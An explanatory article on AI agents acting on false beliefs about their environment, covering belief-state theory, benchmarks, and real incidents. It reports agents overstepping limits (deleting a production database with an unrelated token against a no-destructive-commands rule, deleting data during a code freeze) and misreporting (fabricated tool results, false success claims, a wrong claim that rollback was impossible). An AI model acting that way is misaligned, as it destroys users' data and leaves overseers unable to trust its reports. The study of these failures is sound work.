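# AI agents acting on false beliefs about the state of their environment

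## What it means for an agent to hold a false belief about its environment

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing again. People use agents for jobs such as repairing a program or handling a customer's complaint. The *environment state* is the actual condition of the files, databases, websites, other software or devices that the agent works on. A *false belief* is an untrue statement or assumption about that state on which the agent's later actions or reports depend. For example, an agent sometimes reports work that it did not do, invents a tool's output or misreads a file, and then acts on the error.

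According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of mind use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. This need not involve actively reflecting on it, since only a few of a person's many beliefs can be at the front of the mind at any one time. An agent's belief is likewise whatever the agent takes to be the case when it acts, whether or not the agent is conscious.

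### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The *harness*, the software around the model, puts the user's instruction into a prompt with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a short description of the surroundings, such as the current folder. The model then writes either a final report or a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness, not the model, carries out the request, then adds the *tool output* to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call, which is the final report.

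Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, then runs the tests again and sees them pass. It then writes, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The sentence is true, and the second test run is the evidence for it. But the basic loop ends when the agent makes no further tool call, whether or not the job is done, so it would have ended the same way if the agent had skipped the second run and written the same sentence.

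A model's *context* is all the text and images it can see when it chooses its next action. Codex resends the conversation with every request, Bolin explains, so the model has no other record of the run. Training has given the model general expectations, such as how refund systems usually behave or where programmers usually keep their settings, but it can learn what a particular database currently contains only from what the harness puts in its context. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) express the same limit by treating a software service as a function that takes a request and a state and returns a new state and an output. The agent sees only the request and the output.

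The harness also shapes the agent's view of its environment. When a user's settings forbid a tool call, Claude receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result. When a long run nears the context limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A helper agent returns only its final response, so the main agent never sees the tool outputs behind it.

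A hypothetical case shows how a false belief can arise. A shop's agent is told to refund 40 euros for an order, inform the customer and close the support ticket. It calls the refund tool, but the payment system rejects the request because the return period has expired, and the harness appends this output to the context. The agent then tells the customer that the money is on its way and should arrive within five days. It closes the ticket and reports "refund issued, customer informed, ticket closed". The customer is now waiting for money that was never sent, and the closed ticket no longer appears on the list that an employee would have checked. By the time the agent closed the ticket, its context contained both the rejection and its own message contradicting it.

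### State, observation and belief

The standard mathematics for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the account of Kaelbling et al. (1998), the environment is in some true state s, which the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a, and the state changes to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). The agent then receives an observation o, whose probability O(s′, a, o) depends on the action and the new state. From step to step the agent carries a belief state b, in which b(s) is the probability it gives to the state s. After each action and observation it computes a new belief:

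b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the agent's previous belief. The factor O weights each probability by how well that state fits the agent's new observation, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling et al. illustrate the rule with four squares in a row and a goal on the third. The agent can tell only whether it is on the goal. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to the three squares without the goal, then moves east twice and does not see the goal after either move.

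| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.000 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0.000 | 0.736 |

After the second move, the agent is probably at the east end, but it is not certain. Kaelbling et al. argue for keeping the whole probability distribution over states, because an agent that stored only the most probable state could not tell when it was lost and needed to ask for directions before continuing.

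Only two states matter in the refund case, success and failure. Suppose that after the call, but before any output arrives, the agent gives success a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that a rejection message follows 1 in 1,000 successful refunds and 9 in 10 failed ones. Once the agent sees a rejection message, the rule lowers its probability of success to about 0.02. The context held ample evidence that the refund had failed, so an agent that did this calculation would have had no grounds for its message to the customer.

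Language-model agents do not store such a b(s). *PABU* (2026) points out that standard agents choose their actions directly from the full history of the run, kept as a growing text. Papers about these agents still use the symbol. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), for example, uses it but states explicitly that the agent need not store any such list of probabilities. An observer therefore has to infer the belief from what the agent says and does. The refund agent said that the money was on its way, and it closed the ticket, which would have been sensible if the refund had gone through.

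A more direct method is to interrupt the run with a question. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) take the history up to a given step, append a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key is in the box, and measure the difference between the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They then subtract the difference they get when they ask the question without any history, to remove any bias from the wording alone. They tested 100 cases from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which the agent's reasoning had ignored something it had just observed. Before acting, the agents favoured neither answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, they strongly favoured the wrong one. Seeing the result shifted them only slightly, and on average they still favoured the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. Because they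 chose cases that had already gone wrong, the figures show how the failure develops, but not how often it occurs.

### Four kinds of false belief

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) surveys the research on such errors and sorts them by the stage of the loop at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication between agents. It lists eighteen causes under these five headings. The scheme suits people designing an agent, who can work on one component at a time. It is harder to apply to the record of a run, which often doesn't show the stage at which an error arose. The refund agent may have failed to take in the tool output, or taken it in and planned badly, and the message to the customer would read the same. Sorting errors by what the false belief is *about* avoids this difficulty, because anyone with access to the record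 and the environment can compare the belief with what it describes.

*Beliefs about the outcome of an action* include the refund agent's belief that its action had worked. Lin and colleagues describe a similar category, "execution hallucinations", which they define as claims to have completed steps that the agent never performed. However, their two subtypes (choosing an unsuitable or non-existent tool, and filling in a call wrongly) concern faulty calls more than false claims. An agent can also be wrong about an outcome through no fault of its own. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which collects failures from bug reports on working software, includes tools that return a success message but change nothing. The term "false belief" covers this case, whereas "hallucination" as Lin and colleagues describe it would not, because they say hallucinations typically arise within the agent's own processing.

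*Beliefs about what a tool returned* can be false in two ways. First, the agent may misread a real output. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a set of tests for legal agents, includes examples in which an agent reads a case date of 2018 as 2008, or reads only the first of five relevant statutes that a search returned. Second, the agent may invent an output. One bug report in *AgentRobustBench* describes a model that kept writing past the point where it should have stopped and waited, and so wrote the tool's response itself. Another describes a model that claimed to have data from a tool it had never called. Once *invented tool output* is in the context, it can look much like real output.

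*Beliefs about what a file or screen shows* include assumptions about files that the agent never opened. *StateMirror* (2026) examines 9,595 tool calls in which coding agents relied on something false. In more than 85% of them, the agent made a wrong assumption about the file system or the names available in a Python program, such as assuming that a certain file existed. Where the agents recovered, they used a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models process text) before making a well-founded attempt. In 30.3% of the episodes, they never tried the call again. A call on a missing file tends to produce an error message, which makes the mistake easier to notice than a false report of a refund. For agents that operate a screen, *HalluClear* (2026) distinguishes several ways of misreading a screenshot, including mistaking the status of the whole page and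 mistaking how two elements relate. Here too, the agent may read correctly and still be wrong, because some tools return a stored copy of a state that has since changed.

*Beliefs taken over from old notes or from other agents* can be false before the agent reads them. Suppose the refund agent mistakenly leaves a note saying "refund issued", and the next morning the customer writes again to ask where the money is. A different agent reads the note and advises patience, treating the note as if it were the payment record. Lin and colleagues define a memory hallucination as starting when an agent assumes its stored content is reliable and does not validate it. The way notes are stored makes this worse. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), memory systems for agents record a firm conclusion where the observation behind it was only partial evidence, so a later reader cannot tell whether a note records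 a guess or something observed. In the terms of Kaelbling et al., the system has kept only the most probable state and discarded the probability distribution over states.

One kind of false belief often leads to another. An agent that misreads "rejected" in a tool output has a false belief about that output, and so also about the outcome of its action. It may then write the mistaken outcome into a note for the next agent.

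### Bad choices and lies

A wrong action does not prove a false belief, so *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. For example, if the refund agent had truthfully told the customer about the rejection but then closed the ticket even though the shop's rules allowed an appeal, it would have made a poor choice despite having an accurate picture of its environment.

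Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure the two separately. They had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a small maze to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model was given the whole map as text. They estimated where the model believed it was from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from its choices. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best action under the agent's estimated belief, minus the expected value of the action it took. A gap of zero means the agent acted as well as its belief allowed.

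Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The estimated belief grew vaguer during the reasoning, so the smaller gap did not come from a more precise picture of the maze. In three failures the researchers describe, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The averages should be treated with some caution because they depend on a rough estimate of the agent's goals. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's choices after reasoning, with four directions to choose from. The three collisions do not depend on that estimate, and they show more clearly that an agent can answer correctly about its surroundings and still act against that answer.

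Telling an agent the true state of its environment is a practical way to check whether a false belief is causing it to fail. When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to the history in their household tasks, the agents switched to correct answers and their success rate rose markedly. A false belief had been causing those agents to fail. The same information would have done little for an agent that already knew about the wall.

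A speaker lies by asserting something they believe to be false so that the hearer will believe it. If the refund agent registered the rejection but wrote its message anyway, to keep the customer content or to make the job look finished, it lied to the customer. If it believed the refund had gone through, it passed on an error. The tool output, the message and the closed ticket are identical in both cases. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that belief, intent and truthfulness have no separate locations inside a language model where they could be inspected, and that the same utterance can accompany different hidden intents.

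Suppose an agent tells a customer that a 40-euro refund is on its way when no refund has been issued. The agent's behaviour elsewhere can show whether it holds a false belief or is lying. If it is asked for the total of the day's refunds in a setting where it has nothing to gain from the falsehood, an agent with a false belief would include the 40 euros, while a lying agent would leave them out. The answer may also vary from one question to the next, because the model may have no settled belief about the refund and may have written that the money was on its way only because messages to customers about refunds usually continue like that.

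Researchers explain cases like the refund in three main ways. The first is that the agent misreads the evidence, failing to take in the rejection even though it was in the context. The second is that training rewards the appearance of success, so models learn to write the report that a finished job would have produced. The third is that the surrounding system is at fault because it accepts the agent's report when it could have looked up the payment.

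## Recorded cases from real use

The refund agent is hypothetical, but people who use agents on real files and databases have published accounts of similar failures. Most concern coding agents, which can do lasting damage because they can run commands on a computer. The accounts are usually clear about the commands and the damage, but less clear about what the agent believed, because often the only direct statement of it is an explanation the agent wrote afterwards at the user's request.

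A model writes an explanation of its own actions from its context, like any other text. Programmers argued about the value of these explanations in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the website frontpage. One held that a model asked why it did something can only imitate a human giving reasons. Another agreed that models cannot examine their own past processing, but said that they can reread the record of the run and may find a failed command or a shortened output that the user never saw. A reader can check an agent's claim that a command failed against that record, but cannot check its claim that it panicked.

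### Files moved to a missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs command-line commands. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files in it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's analysis, and the Hacker News discussion preserves some of the commands. The agent correctly found that it could not rename a folder from inside it, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The table shows the rest of the run. Two dots in a path mean the folder one level up, so the agent was trying to put the new folder beside the old one.

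| What the agent did | What it then took to be so | What was so, on Gupta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Ran `mkdir` to create `..\anuraag_xyz project` | The new folder exists | The command failed, and there is no new folder |
| Ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files are in the new folder | Each file in turn has taken the name "anuraag_xyz project" and overwritten the one before |
| Tried to move the subfolders, which `move *` leaves behind | The subfolders can join the files | There is still no folder for them to join |
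| Tried to bring the files back | The files are in the new folder and can return | Only the last file survives |

Suppose the old folder held three files, a.txt, b.txt and c.txt. If the new folder exists, the `move` command puts all three inside it. According to Gupta's analysis, if the folder does not exist, Windows treats the destination as a new name for each file. It renames a.txt to "anuraag_xyz project", then gives b.txt the same name, which destroys the contents of a.txt, then does the same with c.txt, which destroys the contents of b.txt. The command was safe only if `mkdir` had worked, and the agent did not verify this. Gupta blames the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which here would have meant listing the folders after `mkdir` and before `move`.

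Gupta discovered the error when he looked on his desktop for the new folder and could not find it. He asked the agent to undo the moves. Its attempts failed, and it then wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had lost his data. The `mkdir` explanation was the agent's guess about its own run, but news reports later presented it as the established cause.

This case depends on Gupta's account. He posted a log, which the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes as a "purported record" of the full conversation. But he also wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows commands work and that AI had helped him with the analysis. Commenters on Hacker News found problems in that analysis. One wrote that when `move` is given several files and a destination that does not exist, it stops with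 the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", in which case it would have overwritten nothing. Another noticed that the recorded output shows no file called "anuraag_xyz project", although repeated overwriting should have left one file with that name. A third suspected that the agent had moved the files to a folder one level up and then searched for them in the wrong place. Gupta's search of his desktop counts against that idea, but nobody in the discussion established where the files went.

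The false belief is better established than the explanation of the loss, because in each of these versions the agent was wrong about where the files were and kept issuing commands on that basis. Its failure to check looks less careless because, according to the discussion, the agent repeatedly stated during the session that it could see only files inside the project folder, and the destination was outside it. If that was right, the agent could send files to a place where it had no permission to look for them.

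Files can be overwritten this way, whether or not that happened on Gupta's computer. Commenters tested the equivalent Linux command, `mv`. It failed when they gave it three files and a missing folder, but when they gave it a single file, it renamed the file to the missing folder's name and returned exit code 0, which indicates success. An agent that moved its files one at a time could therefore overwrite all but the last and receive a success code for every move.

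In the forum post *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes losing a folder's images. The user had asked the agent to rename hundreds of images and leave the other files in the folder alone. The agent wrote a loop that built each new name from `BASH_REMATCH`, a variable specific to bash, which is a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The agent assumed the loop would run in bash, but the user's Mac was running a different shell, zsh, which leaves that variable empty by default. As a result, every image received the same new name, each `mv` command overwrote the previous file, and about 883 images became one file of roughly 50 KB. About 250 other files in the folder were left untouched, as the user had asked.

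The user found the result in the folder and wrote that the agent should have compared the number of files before and after. That check would have revealed the loss only after it happened. Printing the new names before renaming the files would have revealed the problem in time to prevent the loss, because hundreds of identical names are hard to miss. This user's report is the only evidence for the case, but the mechanism is easier to confirm than Gupta's, because anyone with a Mac can run such a loop on copies of some files.

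### Deletions that reached further than intended

An agent can also know which command it is running but misjudge how much the command will affect. Another Cursor user reports such a case in *Agent wiped D*. After having the agent build a desktop application, the user asked it to delete the files it had downloaded for the job. The deletion failed because the application was still running, which locked its files. The agent tried again with `rmdir /s /q`, a Windows command that removes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. It passed the command from PowerShell to another shell and misplaced the quotation marks around the path. The agent acted as if the command would delete one folder, but Windows applied it to the whole D: drive. The user lost about 80 GB, none of which went to the Recycle Bin, and noticed that the surviving folders were ones that running programs had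 in use. The only evidence for this case, too, is the user's account.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live production database, which those firms relied on. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's side, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the side of Railway, the company that hosted the database.

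The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found that some login details did not match and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data. It needed a token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request with the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, and nine seconds later the production data was gone.

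Both accounts reproduce the request, which does not limit the deletion to staging. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This answer does not distinguish between two possible mistakes. The agent may have thought that the volume belonged only to staging, which would be a false belief about what the identifier referred to. Or it may have thought that Railway would limit the command to the environment in which the agent was working, which would be a false belief about how the service behaves. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab shows which mistake the agent made.

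The answer came after the damage, so it cannot prove that the agent had made either guess when it sent the request. The circumstances offer some support, since the agent was working in staging on a staging problem, which deleting the production database would not have solved. The agent may also not have considered production when it chose to act. Abdelwahab allows for both possibilities when he writes that an agent often does not know the difference between "production" and "staging", or has a wrong model of it. In either case, the action depended on a false assumption about how far the deletion would reach, which counts as a false belief in the sense used here.

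That assumption explains why the damage was so large, but not why the agent deleted anything without asking. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and a standing rule prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. Deleting only staging data would still have broken that rule, so the deletion was a bad choice even given what the agent believed.

Crane discovered the loss quickly and publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

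Railway and Crane agree that Railway's software deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. Crane writes that every Railway token has unlimited powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that were available and concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane believed that the recent backups had been deleted too, and Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters. Railway later recovered the full database and changed its software so that deletions sent by a program, like those made on its website, take effect only after 48 hours.

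### A restore that the agent had ruled out

The best-known case involves a deleted database, and the evidence is stronger that the agent held a false belief about recovering the data than about deleting it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and posting about his progress. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development and called this unacceptable. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* identifies the command as a database push, which changes a database to match the program's code.

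Why the agent ran the command is unclear. It later told Lemkin that it had panicked when some queries came back empty, but this account is the only evidence for either the panic or the empty queries. If the account is accurate, the agent may have concluded that the database held nothing and that rebuilding it would do no harm. A simpler possibility is that it mistook the database for a development copy. Both explanations are guesses, though the second fits Masad's description and one of Replit's remedies, which was to separate development and production databases automatically.

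Lemkin asked about getting the data back, and the agent told him that the rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work in this case. The rollback did work, and the error came to light when Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that Replit had backups and a one-click restore for a project's entire state.

According to Fortune, Lemkin concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known which recovery options it had. The first might be a lie and the second is a false belief, and the successful restore fits both. The agent had no obvious reason to lie, but that is only weak evidence against a lie because nobody can observe the agent's reasons directly.

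The claim also spread to Hackaday, which reported that Replit had no rollback features and that Lemkin had lost everything. This was probably because Lemkin had at first repeated what the agent told him. The Stack was less sympathetic and suggested that he could have read the manual. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent on such a statement before relying on it. If he had not tried the restore, he might have rebuilt by hand a database that he could have recovered with a click.

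### Results from commands that never finished

Gemini CLI and the Cursor agents misjudged the effects of commands they had run. In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it described the results of commands that had not run. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises their reports, including issue 63538 in Claude Code's public bug list.

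Claude Code can send several tool calls in parallel, for example to edit two files and run a test. If one call fails, the harness cancels the others in the batch, even if they are unrelated to the failure. Their results come back empty or with a cancellation notice. According to the summary, the model running the agent, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes made up the output it expected, such as a plausible command result or a line saying that the work was done. The agent believed the cancelled commands had run, and it went on to report or build on results that no tool had returned. In a related report, issue 63884, the agent began to describe results before the parallel tasks had finished.

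According to the title of issue 63538, the model also made up an instruction from the user. An invented instruction gives the agent a false belief about what it has permission to do, whereas an invented test result gives it one about the software. The PocketOS agent broke a rule that it later quoted correctly, but an agent acting on an instruction it invented may not see any rule against what it is doing.

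Users can expose the error by opening the file the agent claims to have written or by rerunning the command separately. The summary also lists warning signs, including a cancellation notice earlier in the same turn and output that looks too clean, such as "all tests pass" with no details. Another is a series of trivial commands, such as `echo alive`, that agents sometimes run after an error. The summary interprets these as a sign that the model is unsure whether the shell still works.

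This evidence is second-hand, and the summary's author has an interest in the subject, maintaining free tools for catching such failures and selling a 19-dollar handbook that documents 130 cases in which Claude Code or its helper agents falsely claimed success. The bug reports show that several users had the problem, but not that cancelled batches cause it, because users who see an invented result will look for something unusual just before it, and a cancellation notice is easy to find. Some users reported that the problem disappeared or became much rarer when they went back to the previous model, Opus 4.7. This suggests that the model contributes to the problem as well as the harness, but these were impressions from daily work, not a controlled comparison.

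The summaries that a harness makes of long sessions can mislead an agent about commands that never finished. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents Claude Code summaries that recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results. The commands had ended with exit code 143, which means that another program had terminated them. Later sessions treated the results as fact and did not recheck them, even when a newer model had taken over.

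The paper traces the error to a confusion between what appeared on the screen and what the command had saved. Suppose a program scores fifty data sets, printing each score as it goes and saving them all to a file at the end. The harness stops it after thirty, so thirty scores are visible in the session but no file exists. If the summary then records that the scoring is complete, the next session may start writing up an analysis of the missing file. The exit code is in the original log beside the scores, but an agent that has only the summary has no reason to suspect a problem, and it starts with a false belief even though it reads its notes correctly and reasons sensibly from them.

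### What the cases share, and why they give no rate

In all of these cases, the agent or a person could have learned the truth with one more check of the environment, such as listing the folders, printing the new file names, finding out which systems used the volume, or trying the restore. The agents went ahead without checking, and the software around them accepted their actions. A person usually found the error, usually by examining the environment rather than reading the agent's report.

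Agents sometimes notice their own errors in time to undo them. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion of another user's lost files posted part of a run in which Claude set out to remove an unused function but deleted the entire file that contained it. Claude's next message was "Oops! I made a mistake. Let me restore the file". It then ran an undo command, which more or less worked, but only because the user had told it to save a version of the project after every terminal command. That comment is the only record of the case.

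It is hard to draw general lessons from published cases. People publish an account when they have lost something, so published accounts are full of irreversible actions and missing backups. The thousands of mistaken tool calls that *StateMirror* collected are probably closer to the ordinary case, in which an agent looks for a file that does not exist, receives an error message and tries something else. Published accounts also miss false reports that nobody checks. A customer who never receives a refund may complain, but if an agent claims to have run a test that it skipped, and the program happens to work, the user may have no reason to suspect the claim.

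The recorded cases cannot show how often agents act on false beliefs. Calculating a rate requires the number of failures and the total number of runs, and published incidents provide neither. The handbook's 130 cases would be one run in a hundred if they came from 13,000 runs, but one in a million if they came from 130 million. The number of users who react to a bug report doesn't measure the rate either, because it only counts people who found the report and cared about it.

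Even a complete count of incidents would reflect users' habits as well as the agents' behavior. Claude Code lets users decide which actions need their approval, but some prefer to let the agent make more decisions alone, partly because it saves time (Fortune, 2026). A user who approves every command might have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, and the same false belief would then not have been reported in the news. To measure how often agents are wrong, researchers have to give them a fixed set of tasks and inspect the environment after every run, including runs the agent reported as successes.

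## The view that agents misread what is in front of them

The refund agent may have written its message based on what it expected to happen, ignoring the rejection in its context. Researchers call this a failure of *grounding*, meaning that the model's words or actions have no basis in the evidence it can see. On this view, the agent is mistaken rather than covering something up, like a person who skims a letter and thinks it says what they expected.

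Incidents from real use rarely test this view, because the agent often had no evidence to misread. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, never checked whether staging and production shared a volume. A fair test needs cases in which the agent's context contained the correct information and the agent acted against it.

### Runs frozen before the decision

*MIRAGE-Bench*, which Zhang and colleagues at Berkeley released in July 2025, is a collection of such cases. It counts an action as hallucinated if the action conflicts with any of three parts of the agent's context: the task instructions, the history of the run, or the latest observation of the environment. For example, an agent might pursue a goal that nobody set, repeat a step it has already completed, or click a button that is not on the page.

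Live runs are hard to compare because one different click early on can lead two agents to different pages. The researchers therefore compared models on single steps, taken from agents' runs in six existing test environments, including a simulated software company. They chose steps where a particular kind of mistake was likely and the context held enough evidence for the right decision. At each step, they froze the run and saved everything the model could see as a *snapshot*. Any model can then choose the next action from the same snapshot. To get more snapshots, the researchers had a language model rewrite details of some of them, such as a colleague's question.

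A *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's run, then reads the agent's chosen action and its *reasoning text*, which the agent writes for itself before it acts. The judge gives 2 points for a faithful response, 0 for a hallucination and 1 for something in between, such as scrolling on in search of a field that does not exist. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots scored 0. The judge agreed with human graders on about three quarters of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

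The snapshots cover six risky situations, one of which has two versions:

| Situation | What the agent faces | Hallucination rate, from best to worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | A colleague asks something that the agent has no way of knowing | 27–50% |
| Unexpected transition | The last action had no effect, and the page is unchanged | 21–56% |
| Unachievable goal | The task names a field, column or product that does not exist | 35–65% |
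| Ill-specified instructions | A bug report blames the wrong cause | 5–49% |
| Flawed history (repetition) | The agent has already tried the same useless action several times | 21–59% |
| Flawed history (error) | A test still shows errors after the agent's repair | 7–40% |
| Pop-up | An advertisement or update notice appears | 0–15% |

Overall, the thirteen models hallucinated in 26 to 44% of snapshots. DeepSeek-reasoner had the lowest rate, but it could not process some of the longest snapshots. Among the models that completed the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 29%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and their makers have since replaced them, so these figures don't describe current models. They also don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the researchers picked moments at which agents tend to go wrong.

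Eleven of the models fell for pop-ups in at most about 2% of snapshots, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15%. The researchers added the pop-ups as text at the end of a written description of the page. They suspect that weaker models overlooked this text, which would explain some of the low rates.

The clearest example of an unexpected transition comes from the simulated company. An agent has to tell several employees, through a chat program, that their passwords are invalid. After messaging Mike Chen, it turns to Mark Johnson. To open Mark's chat, it should click a button and then type his user name. Instead it puts the name inside the click command, which has no effect, so Mike's chat stays open. The next observation clearly shows this, but the agent reasons as if Mark's chat had opened and sends Mark's password to Mike. If Mike replies with a new password of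 his own, the agent may take it for Mark's and set it on both accounts.

A better response takes very little effort. In a similar snapshot, an agent wrote that it seemed not to have reached the right person's chat and clicked the link again. The password case is good evidence for the grounding view because the agent gains nothing from its error. Even an agent that cared only about appearing to succeed would have reason to send the message to the right person.

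### The agent that logged itself out

In a test on a practice website, an agent running the model Llama-3.3-70B had to log in with a user name and password. It typed both and clicked "Login", and the page replaced the "Login" link with one marked "Logout". The agent correctly took this to mean that it had logged in. Then it clicked "Logout", which logged it out and brought back the "Login" link. In its final report, the agent wrote, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

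A program that checked the page after each run recorded a *false success*, meaning the agent reported that the task was complete when it had failed. This happened in 34 of 89 runs with that model. An agent running Mistral Small saw the same page after the same three steps, stopped there and correctly reported the login.

The click and the report are separate mistakes. The agent had just read the page correctly when it clicked "Logout", so the click was a bad choice, or a failure to notice that the job was finished. The report is the grounding error. The agent read the word "Login" accurately and drew the conclusion it had been expecting, although the word now meant the opposite. When three dummy links pushed "Logout" from first to fourth place on the page, none of 26 runs failed. The change only moved the link away from where the agent tended to click, and did not teach the agent when to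 stop.

*EntWorld* (2026), a set of tests on business software, includes a similar case. An agent had everything it needed to answer after five steps, but it misread the page and kept acting. It finally overlooked the key information on the screen and gave a wrong answer.

### Where the expectation comes from

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to fill gaps when developers train them on open-ended dialogue, where a plausible guess often keeps the conversation going. In the simulated company, an agent asked the chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline, and she asked for how long. The agent replied that it "should take about 1-2 weeks", though nothing in its context gave a duration. Agents make the same kind of guess when they assume that a missing button is there or that a colleague has replied when they haven't. The dialogue-training explanation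 is reasonable, but it remains a conjecture because the researchers did not compare models with and without that training.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the expectation comes first. In the study, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted tasks on live websites, with a list of the actions available on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Most often, the model tried to use a control such as "Search" or "Find" that did not exist but suited its plan. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not among its options, when it could have clicked "Shop".

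The researchers then trained a simple detector on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. The detector's *AUROC* was 0.80, meaning that it scored a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Shifting the internal activity in the direction the detector had learned corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. So the model was often already set to choose a non-existent control before it began its answer. But much of the correction disappeared when the list's format changed slightly, and Aghzal and colleagues regard their explanation as only partial.

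This fits the belief inertia that Wang and colleagues measured in household tasks, where agents favoured the wrong answer before they had seen the result of their action. They found that agents neglected observations both when they had only a prompt and when they had been trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, so no single training method seems to be responsible.

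### How agents see a screen

An agent that operates a screen can receive it as a *screenshot*, an image of what a person would see, or as an *accessibility tree*. The tree is a text list of the elements on the page, such as buttons and fields, which software provides mainly for people who use screen readers. Both forms can mislead the agent. *Tactile* (2026) notes that a screenshot usually doesn't show whether a control is enabled or which field will receive typed text. A tree can list elements that are hidden or no longer there. Agents also miss things that are clearly visible. In one example from *HalluClear*, the agent misses that three digits of a PIN have already been entered, although the screen clearly shows them.

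Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, studied what models do when the image and the text disagree. They built 735 short tests from real web, phone and desktop screens, each asking about one visible detail. In one of them, a control reads "Reservations" in the screenshot, and the researchers changed its name in the page's text to "Budget Truck". The model answers once from the screenshot alone and once with both sources. The researchers then calculate the *perception-fusion gap*:

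gap = tests read correctly from the screenshot alone, but answered with the conflicting text when both were present ÷ all tests read correctly from the screenshot alone

On 120 tests with web text, seven models read the screenshot correctly 85 to 93% of the time when it was their only source. When they also received altered text that conflicted with the screenshot, they gave the altered text instead in about 30 to 75% of the cases they could otherwise read correctly. For GPT-5.4, the figure was about 51%. Two people who saw both sources for a subset of the tests followed the altered text 3% of the time.

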